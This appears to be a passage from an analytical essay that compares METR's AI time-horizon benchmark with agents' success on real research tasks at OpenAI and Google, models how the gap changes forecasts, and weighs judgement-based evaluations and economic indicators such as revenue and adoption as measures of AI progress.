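Naam used the data from OpenAI, and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini Argon, to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do in real work. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert each model's index score into a METR time horizon are almost nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and a little over six hours for Google, 41 times as long. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted that AI would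 soon take over AI research, overestimated the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

These gaps are far larger than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for a systematic error in METR's human times. But part of the gap may come from measuring human time differently. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a task that METR would call ten hours long could count as one hour at OpenAI, which would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three.

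The benchmark figure in the comparison, an 80% horizon of nine hours, is also an estimate. It comes from extending the five-point rule beyond the models it was based on, and METR has not measured a nine-hour horizon at 80% for any of these models. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

Another part of the gap comes from tasks that no agent could complete. Researchers sometimes give ambiguous instructions or ask for something impossible, and the agent's tools sometimes fail. If these problems ruin 15% of assignments, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If success falls as gradually with task length as OpenAI's October figures imply, the tasks would have to be about one-eighth as long. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such cases,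 and says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions.

Some real projects even went better than METR's horizons suggested. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra notes that by early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had adapted a large game to run on a different system, jobs that would each take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected from those horizons. All of these projects had very precise specifications, so the gap between test results and real work seems to depend more on how clearly the work is specified than on whether it is real.

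Naam is still right that readers shouldn't treat an hour on METR's chart as an hour of their own work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large fraction of office workers. A nine-hour horizon would sound like a full day's work to those people, even if the same agent could be trusted with only 16 minutes of a specialist's work.

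### A fixed gap and a growing one

A constant gap between the benchmark and real work, like a constant error in the horizons, only delays the trend. The delay is

delay = T · log₂(gap)

where T is the doubling time. A gap of 33 is about five doublings, which takes 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Someone who expected a given change in 2027 should then expect it in late 2028 or 2029. If the horizon for real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmark, the gap itself grows exponentially:

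gap after t months = gap now · 2^(t/T₁ − t/T₂)

T₁ is the doubling time on the benchmark, and T₂ is the doubling time in real work. The table starts from 16 minutes in October 2026 and assumes the benchmark horizon doubles every four months.

| Doubling time in real work | 80% horizon in October 2028 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Gap in October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 17 hours | 2028 | 33 times |
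| 8 months | 2 hours | 2030 | about 260 times |
| 16 months | 45 minutes | 2033 | about 750 times |

The growth rate therefore matters much more for forecasts than the size of the gap today. Naam claims that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence that a gap exists. Four months is about one doubling at METR's pace, and Google has published data for only one period, which can't show a growth rate.

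We can use OpenAI's two time bands for a rough check over a longer period. METR's formula gives the odds of success on a task of length t as (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If we treat the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, we can solve for h and β in each month.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
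| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents' odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and widened the gap between the two horizons. The same thing happened in METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5, so slow growth at 80% isn't unique to real work.

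The 80% result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and its doubling time would have been only six months. It makes little sense for a worse result to produce much faster growth. The calculation has to extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of minutes, so success rates measured directly on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence. The work that people delegate may also have become harder, which would make growth look slower at every level of reliability.

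The gap is therefore large on any interpretation, but whether it is growing isn't clear. METR's finding of a speed-up at Anthropic doesn't settle this, because it comes from scores on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes.

### Work that no program can check

In its November 2026 update, METR included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the results, but said researchers need to do much more work like this.

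Models may be weaker at judgement because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, and nobody can say within minutes whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Neither result shows how quickly models are improving. Like other pass-or-fail scores, a count of zero useful designs could hide progress. If one design in a hundred were useful, a trial of 20 designs would contain no useful ones about four times out of five. If the rate doubled, that would still happen about two times out of three. Scoring each design on a scale from useless to excellent would show smaller improvements, but people would have to agree on the scores.

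OpenAI's researchers similarly said, according to Infobae, that agents lack "research taste" and sometimes produce low-quality work that needs close review. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with all the ideas they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts rely on memory, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that agents now do more than carry out instructions.

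Agents that lack good judgement can still be valuable if they work for people who have it. Infobae describes a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

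If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, as the headcount answer implies, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The true figure would be lower if the last 40 people add less than the first 60, as they often do in a large team. Even 1.7 is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but it is based on an answer to a hypothetical question.

### More code, more customers, more money

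Some people would rather avoid these measurement problems by looking at the economy. The commentator Richard Hanania, who cites Naam's key chart as a sign that capability graphs may mislead, writes that those who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators. Money has a true zero, and customers pay for useful work whether or not a program can check it. Measuring in money also combines many kinds of work by what people will pay for them, which no benchmark does.

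Different economic measures grow at very different speeds. By Todd's estimates, the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI has been growing by multiples each year. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. At a constant growth rate, that share would grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and take more than two years to double. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed the Census Bureau results in August 2026.

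Revenue can grow much faster than adoption because it is the number of customers multiplied by what each one spends. If a company's customer base grows 1.35 times in a year while its revenue quadruples, the average customer must be spending about three times as much. The adoption figure counts a firm once, whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or every department runs agents all day. Spending can also rise quickly without any new users. TechRadar reports that the daily cost for an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile more than doubled between September and October. However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that rising costs can reflect more expensive models or changes in how the agents behave, as well as more activity.

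More activity doesn't always lead to more finished work, either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan summarized in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. The releases might have been larger or better, but downloads did not rise to match. Other steps in making a product that people want, such as agreeing on what to build, testing it and finding users, may not have become much faster.

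Revenue comes closer than activity to measuring value, since customers have decided the result is worth paying for. But it responds slowly to new abilities. A hospital or bank may need years to approve a system, connect it to its records and retrain its staff. Most such customers would not use a much better model this year even if it came out tomorrow, and revenue could keep growing for years as they caught up, even if AI stopped improving today. Revenue growth therefore reflects wider use of old abilities as well as the arrival of new ones.

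Falling prices can hide progress too. If a task becomes ten times cheaper and customers buy ten times as much of it, revenue doesn't change. Share prices, by contrast, can rise before any progress happens, because they reflect what investors expect AI to do later. Those expectations may partly come from METR's chart, so a rising share price may not be independent evidence that the chart is right.

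Money is probably the least bad single measure of how much AI currently matters to its customers, but it is a poor measure of how fast capability is growing. Tests on fixed tasks are still better for that. A company could measure what agents contribute to its output by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing what the two halves finish. It would have to wait until the products were complete, and by then it would probably be using newer agents.
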